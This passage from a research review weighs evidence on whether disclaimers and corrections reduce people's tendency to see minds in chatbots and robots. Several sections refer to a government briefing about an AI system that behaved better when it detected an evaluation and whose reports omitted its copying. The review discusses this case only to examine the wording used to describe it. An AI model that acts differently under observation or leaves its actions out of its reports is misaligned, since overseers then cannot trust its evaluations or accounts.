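Another possibility is that people already knew the machine account, so they learned little from the video. More than 86% of participants in the first experiment had used ChatGPT, and fewer than 1% had never heard of it. But 79% had never heard of the companion chatbot Replika, and 84% had never heard of Nomi, a similar product, so the idea of a language model as a friend was probably new to many of them. People who watched no video gave much the same ratings as those who watched the machine or tool video, which also fits this explanation.

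But using ChatGPT does not teach anyone about next-word prediction, and Chen and colleagues had deliberately recruited people who knew little about AI. The machine video evidently had some effect, since those who watched it felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7) and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). The researchers tested viewers' understanding of text prediction only after the video, however, so they could not tell who had learned something from it.

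The most convincing explanation, at least for the cognitive ratings, is that viewers saw no conflict between the mechanism and the mental capacities. Viewers of the machine video were never told that language models lack thoughts, understanding or intentions, and that conclusion, like "it feels nothing", does not follow from text prediction alone. The list of capacities also included "doing computations" and "remembering things", and learning how a computer program works gives no obvious reason to deny either.

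The script itself used some psychological vocabulary. The narrator said that models had "learned" from conversations and essays, called one stage of prediction "context understanding", and explained that a mechanism named attention helps a model "pay attention" to clues. "Paying attention" was also one of the 40 capacities, so a viewer who gave it a high rating could reasonably have been following the explanation. These are standard technical terms, and it is hard to describe a language model accurately without using any of them.

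The companion video asserted that models have social and mental qualities, while the machine video left viewers to infer that models lack them, so the two were not opposites. Researchers could test how much this matters by adding a version of the machine video that ends with an explicit denial, such as "the model has no intentions". If ratings fell only after that version, the denial would be the cause, and just stating that models predict text would be a poor substitute. But the technical facts alone may not support such a denial.

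Explaining why people see minds in machines would be a less contentious addition. Freire and colleagues describe Birch's proposal for a short introduction that people would read before using a chatbot at length. The introduction would explain what kind of system the chatbot is, the limits of its apparent agency, and how human-like cues may affect the user's responses. The machine video covered only the first of these topics.

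### Longer courses and training

Educators have more time than the writer of a disclaimer, so their results might show what an explanation can achieve under good conditions. In *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025) tested two online modules, each about 25 minutes long, designed to help people recognise how voice assistants such as Alexa can influence them. University students rated the assistants before and after taking one of the modules; 36 took the first and 34 took the second.

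One module explained why people treat technology as human. It opened with a 1944 animation in which viewers see simple moving shapes as characters, then covered research showing that people apply to computers social habits such as returning favours and gender stereotyping. After this module, students rated assistants slightly lower on agency, a scale made up of "self-reliant", "rational", "intentional" and "intelligent". The average fell from 3.64 to 3.47 out of 5, or by 0.36 standard deviations. Ratings of how sociable, lifelike or disturbing the assistants seemed did not reliably change.

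The other module covered design features that make assistants seem human, such as emotional language, and taught strategies for resisting persuasion. Agency ratings hardly changed with this module. Ratings of how sociable the assistants seemed fell by 0.17 points and ratings of how lifelike they seemed fell by 0.13, but neither drop was statistically significant.

Markus and colleagues take these results as evidence that training reduces anthropomorphism. The support is weak, since only one of the eight tests, four after each module, found a clear reduction. There was also no control group. Students who have just spent 25 minutes reading about the dangers of seeing assistants as human can guess which answers the researchers hope for, and some may change their ratings to match. Trust in how the assistants handle private information fell more clearly, by 0.33 of a point after one module and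 0.43 after the other. As with the machine video, people's willingness to rely on a system seems easier to change than their beliefs about its mind.

Neither module taught students how the assistants process language, so the one clear reduction in perceived agency followed an explanation of human psychology. Freire and colleagues describe research by Van Brummelen and colleagues in which students did study the technology, in a week of workshops on programming Alexa. Afterwards the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and their ratings of how human-like it was did not significantly fall. Freire and colleagues conclude that courses should discuss anthropomorphism directly, because technical instruction may not reduce it.

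Han and Lee (2025), in *Learner perception changes of ChatGPT over ten days*, surveyed 23 people before and after a Python programming course in which the learners used ChatGPT. By the end, the learners saw ChatGPT as more human-like and trusted it more, but they also worried more about privacy.

Han and Lee's result isn't evidence that technical knowledge backfires, because the course they studied taught programming with ChatGPT's help, not how ChatGPT works. The learners also spent much of their time getting useful answers from ChatGPT, which could have raised their opinion of it. Colombatto and Fleming's survey fits this explanation, since more frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it, according to the University of Waterloo. But that finding is a correlation, and people who already see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy using it more.

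The Alexa workshops have a similar problem, because students learned about the assistant and built things with it during the same week. A researcher could separate the two influences only by having one group study how a system works without using it and another use it without the lessons. The contrast with Theta suggests that the quality of the experience matters too. People who worked with a model that often contradicted itself tended to credit it with less thinking, while people whose chatbot helped them through a course saw it as more human-like.

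### When the caveat is about training data

The short notices that companies attach to chatbots usually warn about errors without explaining how the chatbot works. Researchers in Germany tested a warning of this kind with 508 adults in October 2023. They asked participants to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then showed everyone the same conversation, in which a chatbot called ChatAI gave a user correct information. One group had first read that ChatAI's data sources were unknown, so its answers might be of poor quality.

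The caveat did not reliably change how trustworthy people found the chatbot (an estimated effect of about 0.14 standard deviations) or how credible they found its answers (about 0.12). People who had read the caveat rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but this effect, about 0.2 standard deviations, was smaller than the 0.3 the researchers had decided in advance would be worth noticing. Participants' ratings were much more closely related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to whether they had read the caveat.

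This result provides little evidence about whether a mechanistic disclaimer affects the mental states people attribute to an AI. ChatAI's caveat was about where its information came from, and a reader could accept it whether or not they believed the chatbot thinks. Judging that something is trustworthy is also different from judging that it has a mind, since most people trust a thermometer without attributing beliefs to it.

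The experiment is better evidence of how easily readers overlook or forget a caveat. When the researchers asked participants whether they had been told about ChatAI's data sources, 55% answered incorrectly. Excluding these people did not substantially change the results, so inattention cannot fully explain them. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, made viewers stay on the page for the length of each video and then write down something they had learned. Nothing makes readers pay attention to a sentence at the top of a briefing, so its effect is likely to be even weaker.

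### The untested combination

None of these studies put a mechanistic disclaimer before a human-like text. They tested an explanation by itself or a caveat before an ordinary chatbot answer, so they cannot show whether an explanation reduces the effect of human-like wording that readers see later. Hou and colleagues' articles combined technical explanation with human-like wording, but everyone who read them got the explanation.

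The design of a student project, Horowitz's *In AI We Trust?*, comes somewhat closer. In it, 200 undergraduates at Worcester State University read an introduction to AI written in either technical or anthropomorphic language. They answered questions about trust, anxiety, anthropomorphism and their understanding of AI before reading, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. Horowitz predicted that the technical version would reduce anthropomorphism and increase trust, but the abstract reports no results. The follow-up could show whether an effect lasts, which the video experiments did not measure. But each student read only one version, so the project cannot show what happens when an anthropomorphic account follows a technical one.

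Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear which of two conflicting messages would prevail. Their existing videos could provide a first test. One group would watch the machine video and another the tool video, and then both would watch the companion video, so that both groups spent the same time learning about language models. In the first experiment, the companion video raised ratings by about 0.32 of a point over watching nothing, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations. If the machine video halved that increase and the tool video did not change it, researchers would need roughly 450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

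## Do disclaimers survive a conversation with the system?

The experiments closest to testing a disclaimer followed by human-like prose use conversation instead. In these experiments, people learn that a machine has no motives, feelings or human identity, and then the machine talks to them in a human-like way.

The disclaimers survived conversation in part. Most adults who read that a chatbot had no motives still agreed that it had none after talking to it, but on average they gave it middling ratings for empathy. Children who were repeatedly told that a robot lacked human psychology saw it as much less human-like, but felt about as close to it. Labelling a chatbot as a machine can change what customers do, but there is little evidence that it changes what people think about the chatbot's mind.

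### Politeness to machines

The idea that a technical explanation should be enough to dispel a program's apparent magic is as old as chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, built in the 1960s, searched the user's text for keywords and replied using scripted rules, most famously in the style of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that once someone explains a program's inner workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". By later accounts, many early users credited ELIZA with understanding despite such explanations. But these accounts are anecdotal, and nobody measured what the same users would have thought without an explanation.

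*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people applied social rules to computers, including gender stereotypes. Nass and Moon called this mindless, meaning that people do it automatically, without believing that the computer is a person. If they are right, a disclaimer could correct someone's beliefs about a machine without changing how they behave towards it.

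The best-known of these experiments, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks them than when someone else does, and participants did the same with the computer, giving it an average of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. The participants used computers every day, and the program called itself "this computer" and never "I".

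Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure with 132 people in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* and did not replicate the result. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. However, the original experiment had just ten people in each group, so it may have greatly overestimated the effect. Participants in the replication may also have assumed that the two computers shared data, and been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still respond socially to language models, which are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues.

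Politeness is also weak evidence that people attribute mental states to a chatbot, since they may thank it out of habit. To find out whether a disclaimer still affects how people see the system after a conversation, researchers need to ask them what they think it is like.

### A chatbot with "no motives"

For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited 310 people to try a mental health support chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Before the conversation, each person read that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about the user, or that it was manipulative. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that the "no motives" group was told the chatbot was just a text-completion program. That is close to the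 caveat in the government briefing, but it also explicitly denies that the chatbot has motives.

About half of each group then talked for up to half an hour to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT, and the rest to a version of ELIZA. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 79% of the "no motives" group said afterwards that the chatbot had no motives, and 88% of the "caring" group said that it cared. Far fewer people accepted the warning about manipulation, 44% according to MIT News and 24% according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). The lower figure is more plausible, because the study's published averages imply that only about 16 of GPT-3's 160 users across all groups thought it manipulative.

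Participants also rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7:

| Statement before the conversation | GPT-3: trustworthy | GPT-3: empathetic | ELIZA: trustworthy | ELIZA: empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 1.88 | 1.49 |
| Caring | 5.13 | 5.24 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 3.88 | 2.02 | 1.62 |

The statement mattered for GPT-3, but the chatbot's behaviour mattered more. Among GPT-3's users, empathy ratings were 1.09 points higher in the "caring" group than in the "no motives" group. Among people who had read the "no motives" statement, ratings differed by 2.66 points between GPT-3 and ELIZA users. The ELIZA users were a somewhat different sample, with fewer graduates, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. ELIZA's behaviour could also outweigh a favourable description. About 54 of its 150 users had read that it cared, but the published averages imply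 that only about 15 of the 150 concluded that it did.

People who thought GPT-3 had no motives still rated its empathy above the lowest possible score on average. If 79% of GPT-3 users in this group accepted the statement that it had no motives, their ratings must have averaged at least about 3.4 to produce the group's average of 4.15, even if everyone else gave it a 7. They may have meant only that its replies sounded empathetic, which is compatible with its having no motives. Or they may have believed what they had read but not applied it when responding to the conversation. The ratings are compatible with both explanations.

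The study also can't show how much the conversation changed participants' views, because they gave no ratings beforehand. Every group read a statement about the chatbot's motives before talking to it, so there was no baseline for comparison. The "no motives" statement may have lowered ratings, or it may have had no effect while the "caring" statement raised them, as the companion video did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Some participants may also have simply repeated the statement they had read when asked about motives.

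The published analysis of the messages' emotional tone only partly supports the feedback loop MIT News describes, in which people who believe a chatbot cares write more warmly to it and it replies more warmly in turn. When users thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both sides of the conversation became more negative. When they thought it was caring, their own messages showed no reliable trend, and GPT-3's became slightly more positive by only one of two scoring methods. Users who thought it had no motives showed no reliable trend. The analysis grouped people by what they concluded about the chatbot, so a conversation that went badly might have caused the belief in manipulation.

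These findings come from a single session with a now-obsolete model. Later systems converse much more fluently, and if the contrast between ELIZA and GPT-3 is a guide, a conversation today would do more to counteract a disclaimer.

### Denying a robot's human psychology

A stronger disclaimer can have a much larger effect, at least on children. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) studied 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An adult experimenter interrupted 14 times. She explained to half of the children that the robot lacked intelligence, self-consciousness, emotions, an identity or an understanding of others, and made remarks of the same length about other things to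 the rest. After the story, for example, she told the first group that someone had put it into Nao's computer beforehand, because robots can only say what is in their computer. She talked to the other group about the dragons and wizards in fairy tales.

The children then answered questions on five-point scales:

| Measure | Unrelated remarks | Disclosure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
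| Alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 1.3 |
| Human-like | 3.53 | 2.22 | 2.1 |
| Similar to the child | 2.74 | 1.89 | 1.2 |
| Feels like being with someone | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.4 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.6 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.2 (not significant) |

These effects are very large for beliefs about the robot but much smaller for how the children related to it. The difference in closeness could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from a slight increase to a drop of nearly 0.4 points. Children who heard 14 denials still rated both trust and closeness well above the middle of the scale.

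Some of the largest effects probably reflect children repeating what they had just been told. A second scale of human-likeness covered capacities that the experimenter had just denied, and the average score fell from 3.53 to 1.60. When children placed Nao on a nine-point line between a human and a machine, the averages were 5.03 and 6.00, a difference of less than 0.6 standard deviations. This smaller difference is a more convincing estimate of how much their general view of the robot changed.

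Earlier studies had found little or no effect from explaining that a robot is a machine. Van Straten and colleagues report that children kept attributing feelings and free will to a robot after watching someone program it, and that introducing a robot as a machine instead of a friend did not change how children saw its mind. The researchers suggest this is because children see no contradiction in a robot having a mind and being built and controlled by people. That explanation fits the finding that the machine video did not lower adults' ratings, and it suggests that disclaimers need to deny mental capacities explicitly.

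But the comparison is confounded, because the new disclosure was also far more frequent than the old ones and combined denials with facts about programming. Those facts also ruled out more than "trained to predict text" does. If a person wrote Nao's story in advance, Nao did not think of it. Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance, so the same argument doesn't apply to a chatbot.

In another experiment by the Amsterdam group, *The wizard and I* (2022), some of the 168 children could see that a person was operating the robot remotely. These children judged the robot less autonomous and less human-like, but they trusted it as much and felt as close to it as the others. Here too, the explanation gave children an obvious alternative to the robot's mind, in this case the operator's.

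van Straten and colleagues had chosen not to let Nao deliver the disclosures itself, since a robot that describes its own limits might seem self-aware. *Transparent robots* (2023) tested exactly this with 276 children aged eight to ten. A robot that told children about its machine status and its lack of human psychology reduced both trust and closeness, and a statistical analysis linked both reductions to the children seeing the robot as less human-like. The fall in closeness differs from the first experiment. The larger sample may have detected a small effect that the first one missed, or a denial may carry more weight when it comes from the robot.

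The children in the first experiment heard a correction about every 50 seconds, from an adult sitting beside them, just after the behaviour it concerned. An official reading a briefing gets nothing like this. The experiments show that a disclaimer can change how human-like a machine seems even while the machine behaves socially, but they do not show that a single sentence would do so for an adult.

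### Reminders that a companion is not human

Some lawmakers now require repeated disclaimers for companion chatbots, which offer friendship or emotional support. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, described the rules in an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*. She said a New York law requires platforms to remind users at least every three hours that no human is on the other end and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar law in October 2025 that focuses more narrowly on minors.

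This kind of reminder states what the companion is not and denies that it has an experience. It doesn't explain how the system works, so it isn't strictly a mechanistic disclaimer. It also appears far less often than the disclosures in the robot experiment. The first reminder comes after three hours, and a conversation as long as those with GPT-3 would end well before then.

Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may fail or even do harm. The evidence is stronger that reminders may fail. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* cites multiple studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew all along that they weren't human and formed strong attachments anyway. Those people would learn nothing new from a reminder,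 which counts against lawmakers' assumption that people become less dependent on a chatbot when they remember it isn't human.

Such studies cannot show that reminders have no effect, because they include only people who became attached despite knowing they were talking to a machine. Others may have kept their distance because they knew this, and they would not appear in a study of relationships with chatbots. A reminder during a conversation may also influence people more than knowing the fact in the background. To test this, an experiment would have to assign reminders at random and track users' attachment over weeks.

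Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer that reminders could deepen attachment by encouraging people to confide in chatbots. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip about them, and confiding is known to strengthen feelings of closeness. Research supports both claims, but the conclusion about reminders is a conjecture. In the robot experiments, disclosure left closeness unchanged or reduced it. This is some evidence against the conjecture, but those children had only just met the robot and were not relying on it for support.

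Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could cause distress. Research on a "bittersweet paradox" finds that some users get real support from a chatbot while feeling sad that it is artificial, so it is reasonable to expect a badly timed reminder to hurt a lonely person. They worry most that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wishes to join the chatbot in its own reality, and they cite a young person who expressed that wish in a final message. This case is a reason to word and time reminders carefully, but it does not show that a reminder caused harm. Campos-Castillo told Higley that it is unclear whether an interest in alternate realities led some teenagers to risky chatbot use, or whether other distress led to both.

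The two researchers want studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them. They do not oppose all reminders, and UW-Milwaukee reports their view that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations. A single three-hour rule applies the same way however emotional the conversation is.

### Labels that change behaviour

Customer service offers better evidence of what a "not human" notice does, because companies can randomly choose which customers get one. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which a voice chatbot offered jobs to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot, drivers' response rates fell by about 11%. Drivers were more likely to respond and to show interest in accepting an order when the chatbot used interjections and filler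 words, which offset some of the negative effect of disclosure.

In this large test, human-like behaviour after a disclaimer weakened the disclaimer's effect. But Xu and colleagues report only responses, conversation length and interest in orders, not what drivers thought about the chatbot's mind. They suggest that human-like speech increased trust. Drivers may also have found the chatbot easier to listen to, or been slower to hang up on it.

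An earlier field experiment by Luo and colleagues found a much larger effect: purchases fell by 79.7% when a voice bot identified itself at the start of a call. van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal (2024), in *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots*, describe this result along with more mixed ones. In some studies, disclosure reduced trust only for high-stakes services. When a chatbot failed to solve the customer's problem, disclosure increased trust.

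van der Goot and colleagues also measured beliefs. They had 194 people discuss a food order with a chatbot that introduced itself either as "Sara" or as "Sara, a chatbot". The label had no significant effect on how human-like Sara seemed, on the sense of being with someone, or on whether people thought they were dealing with a machine. Participants may have guessed what Sara was in either case, or may not have noticed the extra words. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects. In separate interviews with eight people, what mattered to users was a friendly tone and a willingness to help, whether or not the chatbot had disclosed what it was.

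Together, these experiments suggest that a label can change behaviour without changing beliefs about minds, but no single experiment demonstrates this, because the behaviour and the beliefs were measured in different studies, with different chatbots and different stakes. The field experiments also tested whether it matters that people are told they are dealing with a machine, which is more basic information than a mechanistic disclaimer gives. Someone who answers a call may believe that a person is speaking until the label corrects them, and Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people behaved more socially towards an interviewer labelled as human than towards the same interviewer labelled as a computer. The officials reading the government briefing already know that the system is a machine, so telling them that it predicts text may influence their behaviour much less.

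### Changing the system's own words

Developers could make the output less human-like instead of relying on a disclaimer to counteract it. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, compiled an inventory of ways to do this. These include removing "I", avoiding verbs such as "think", mentioning how developers built the system, and adding statements such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Of the 11 papers in their review that proposed changes to output, only five tested whether the changes made systems seem less human-like.

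Cheng and colleagues also asked 350 people to rewrite chatbot responses to make them less human-like. In about 80% of the examples, at least one participant saw something human-like. A single phrase could create several impressions. For example, "I'm sorry" suggests an emotion, sympathy for the user and a sense of self. The statement about personal opinions has a similar problem because it uses the first person to deny a human quality. The example of the robot that described its own limits suggests that such a denial can still work on balance.

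Warnings about reliability are hard to word well. Some participants took "maybe", and even "Confidence: 100%", as signs that the system could reflect on whether it was right. A chatbot that adds a caveat to its answers may therefore make users more careful about the facts but also give them another reason to think it has a mind.

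## Does a caveat work better before or after the claim it corrects?

Writers usually put a mechanistic disclaimer first, so that readers have it in mind when they reach words that describe the AI in human terms. Research on misinformation gives some reason to doubt this order. In one large experiment, one-word corrections improved people's judgements a week later if they came after a headline, but did little if they came before it. A more detailed correction worked about as well in either position. None of this research concerned descriptions of AI, and a loose description differs from a false claim in ways that could change the result.

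### Remembering a correction without using it

The continued influence effect is best known from a story about a warehouse fire. *I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes the original experiment, published by Johnson and Seifert in 1994. American psychology students read a series of short messages about the fire investigation. They read that the fire may have started with a short circuit in a closet, and that the closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders. A later message said that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but those who had read the false message referred to the paint and cylinders more often when explaining the fire.

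People might do this simply because they recently read about paint and cylinders. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested that possibility with 61 students. Some read that the materials were in the closet, and others read that a shop across the street sold them. Students who read about the closet made an average of 3.9 inferences involving the materials if they saw no correction and 3.4 if they did, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who read about the shop made only 1.1, although 80% could recall what it sold. It seems that students kept using the false detail because it explained the fire.

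A second experiment, with 81 students, supports this reading. Students told only that the closet had been empty made an average of 4.1 inferences, almost the same as the 4.3 among students who saw no correction. When another message added that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, the average fell to 2.6. That is close to the 2.1 among students who had read about the rags but never about materials in the closet. But students given this alternative explanation still mentioned the paint or cylinders directly about 3.3 times on average, compared with 0.3 for those who had never read about them.

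In the government briefing, "hid its intentions" has much the same role as the gas cylinders. It explains why the system behaved better when its files mentioned an evaluation and why its reports left out the copying, while "trained to predict text" explains neither. An official who accepts the opening caveat may therefore still cite hidden intentions when a colleague asks why the reports were incomplete.

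The effect is probably smaller than the early experiments suggested. Laurent and colleagues repeated the 1994 experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided points between possible explanations. Those who had read the false message and its correction gave the false explanation 21.7 points out of 60, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 1.29. That is less than half the original difference of 1.52.

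How often people keep using a corrected claim also varies widely between stories. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* compares the warehouse fire with a story about a van crash. Among people who read about the fire, 50% to 81% acknowledged the correction but still referred to the false claim, depending on the type of correction. Among those who read about the van crash, only 18% to 25% did so, and most recalled the correction and never used the false claim. The warehouse story is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many officials would reason from a phrase they had accepted as shorthand.

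A correction may also put an idea into people's heads. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) included people who never saw the false message, only a correction saying that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and cylinders had been empty. Across two experiments with 323 people, this group blamed the paint and cylinders about as often as people who had read both the claim and its correction. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that people remember a possible cause without remembering that it was ruled out. Laurent and colleagues object that the similar scores could also mean the correction had removed all the influence of the original claim. If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, a disclaimer such as "the system does not secretly want anything" could give some readers a suspicion they would never otherwise have had.

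### Warnings given in advance

In these experiments the correction came after the false claim, while a disclaimer normally comes first. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) tested whether an advance warning makes a later correction more effective. The researchers gave 125 students a story about a minibus accident in which an early message said the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. In four of the five groups, a later message said the passengers were not elderly. The students then answered questions such as why the passengers had trouble getting out, and the researchers counted references to old age.

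One group first read a general warning that the media sometimes publish information without checking it. Another read a specific warning that people keep relying on information after its retraction. The specific warning included two examples, the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and jurors' use of inadmissible evidence, and an instruction not to rely on outdated information when answering.

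| What participants read | Average references to old age (maximum 20) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.1 |
| Correction only | 4.0 |
| General warning, then correction | 3.4 |
| Specific warning, then correction | 2.1 |
| Correction that also said who the passengers were | 2.2 |

The general warning did not reliably improve on the correction alone, except among people who later remembered the correction. The specific warning roughly halved references. It worked about as well as telling readers that the passengers were really college hockey players going home from a victory party.

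Ecker and colleagues then combined the specific warning with the information about the hockey players. The average number of references to old age fell to 1.0, but 17 of the 42 people in this group still made at least one. Seventeen of the 42 also said whether they had believed the correction. Those who doubted it referred to old age no more often than those who believed it, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

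The specific warning gives only limited support for putting caveats first. It included instructions for answering the questions, which people did after a 15-minute break, and some of its success may come from those instructions. It also seems to have depended on a later correction. In the second experiment, the 25 people who read the specific warning but no correction averaged 4.6 references to old age, close to the 5.1 among people in the first experiment who had read neither. Ecker and colleagues think the warning helped people mark the earlier claim as outdated when they reached the correction, and check their memories more carefully afterwards. The government briefing's opening line, that words like "wants" are shorthand, resembles the general warning, but nothing later in the briefing retracts "hid its intentions", so there is no correction for the line to strengthen.

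Fiction offers a closer parallel, since readers know from the start that they should not take everything in a story literally. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning Errors from Fiction*, gave students short stories that contained factual errors about the world, then tested their general knowledge. Warning the students about errors did not reduce how often they repeated them. Giving warned students easier stories, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes, did not help either. Asking students to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

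These results suggest that readers can know that a text contains unreliable statements and still not check each one as they read. An opening disclaimer depends on that checking, because officials have to notice, several sentences later, that "realised" and "hid" belong to the same category as "wants". Checking would be harder for the officials than for Marsh and Fazio's students, who might already have known some of the facts that the stories got wrong. Few officials will know anything about this system beyond what the briefing contains.

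### The same correction in three positions

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tested whether a correction's position matters by keeping the correction the same and changing when it appeared. They ran two nearly identical experiments with 2,683 participants. Each person rated the accuracy of 36 news headlines from social media on a scale from 1 to 4. Half the headlines came from mainstream news outlets, and a fact-checking website had identified the other half as fabricated.

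A tag reading "true" or "false" appeared immediately before each headline, on the same screen as the headline, or immediately after the participant rated it. A control group saw no tags. One week later, everyone rated the same 36 headlines again, without tags.

| When the tag appeared | Change in misclassified headlines after a week, compared with no tags | Change in accuracy ratings of false headlines |
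|---|---|---|
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer | −0.12 |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer | −0.08 |
| Before the headline | 6.6% more (first experiment), 5.7% fewer (second) | +0.04 (not significant) |

The percentages are relative to the control group's errors. If people who saw no tags misjudged 12 of the 36 headlines, those who saw tags afterwards would misjudge about nine, and those who saw them alongside the headlines about 11. Those who saw the tags first would misjudge about 13 or 11, depending on the experiment. The ranking of the timings did not depend on people's political knowledge or their analytic thinking scores. Tags shown afterwards also worked best for headlines that suited participants' politics.

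The advantage of showing tags after the headline came mostly from true headlines. For false headlines, tags shown after and tags shown alongside reduced belief by amounts that were not reliably different, and both clearly worked better than tags shown before. A disclaimer is mainly meant to stop readers drawing a conclusion, so the results for false headlines are more relevant to it. Writers therefore have good reason not to put a caveat before the claim, but little reason to put it in the next sentence rather than the same one.

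Brashier and colleagues attribute the benefit of late tags to feedback. Participants had just judged the headline, so they learned from the tag whether they were right. People remember feedback better when it surprises them, either because they were confidently wrong or because an uncertain guess was correct. A tag that comes first reveals the answer before people judge the headline. It may also lead them to ignore a headline they already know is false, so they never form a memory of it as false.

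A tag before the claim was the least effective, which suggests that corrected claims don't persist simply because people refuse to change their minds. If that were the reason, a tag beforehand should have worked best, because there would have been no belief to change. Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and its correction, and that the correction fades from memory. *You don't have to tell a story!* reports an experiment that fits this account. Average memory scores were 0.81 on an immediate test and 0.62 on a delayed one, and corrections had less effect on people's reasoning after the delay.

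If late tags work better because they act as feedback, they should have less of an advantage when readers form only a weak impression, as Brashier and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants rated every headline, so they always had a fresh judgement for the tag to confirm or overturn. Someone scrolling through social media may not form such a clear judgement, and the same is likely true of an official who reads a briefing quickly between meetings.

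### Misleading by implication

A "false" tag suits a fabricated headline, but human-like descriptions of AI, such as the ambiguous "hid its intentions", more often mislead by what they suggest. Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, studied this kind of wording. ("Debunking" means correcting a claim after people have met it, and "prebunking" means doing so beforehand.)

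Tay and colleagues recruited 735 Americans to read an article about fair trade. One version stated that middlemen take up to 95% of the extra money consumers pay. Another only insinuated it, for instance by mentioning an acquaintance who had bought a beachfront property since joining a fair-trade organisation. A control group read a neutral description. Some participants also read a detailed correction, which had the same wording whether it came before or after the misleading article. It named the false claim, presented evidence against it, and explained how fake experts and anecdotes mislead people.

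Participants then divided points between possible conclusions, such as that people who buy fair-trade products are helping farmers or that they are "being taken advantage of". The table shows how much more weight each group gave to the misleading conclusions than the control group did, in standard deviations:

| | No correction | Correction before | Correction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied claim | 1.39 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
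| Explicit claim | 1.54 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The correction removed more than half of the effect in every case. It appeared to work somewhat better after the article than before it, but the difference on this measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). When participants wrote a social media post about fair trade, those who had read the correction after the article were less likely to repeat the misleading message than those who had read it before. The evidence for that difference was modest (p = 0.034), and the researchers ran many tests. Neither the type of claim nor the correction reliably changed how much people offered to pay for fair-trade products.

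Tay and colleagues expected that implied claims would be harder to correct and that correcting them beforehand would work better. They found no good evidence for either prediction. This is mildly encouraging for disclaimers, because it suggests that readers can resist a conclusion that the text never states. But the correction in the study spelled out that conclusion and gave evidence against it, which a disclaimer like "words like 'wants' are shorthand" does not do.

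Position seems to have mattered less in Tay and colleagues' study than in Brashier and colleagues' experiments. People may remember a full explanation wherever it appears, while a one-word tag may need to come as feedback after the claim. The effect of position may also take time to appear. Tay and colleagues' whole study took about 11 minutes, whereas Brashier and colleagues' participants came back after a week. Because the experiments differ in both the type of correction and the delay, comparing them does not show which matters.

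Other direct comparisons have had conflicting results. Tay and colleagues cite one study in which correcting vaccine misinformation worked only before people saw it, and another in which correcting beforehand countered the politicisation of science better than correcting afterwards. In a third, later corrections worked whether they gave facts or exposed faulty logic, while earlier ones worked only if they exposed the logic. "After is better" is a reasonable guess about short corrections, but the evidence is too mixed for a general rule.

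### Why a loose description is a different problem

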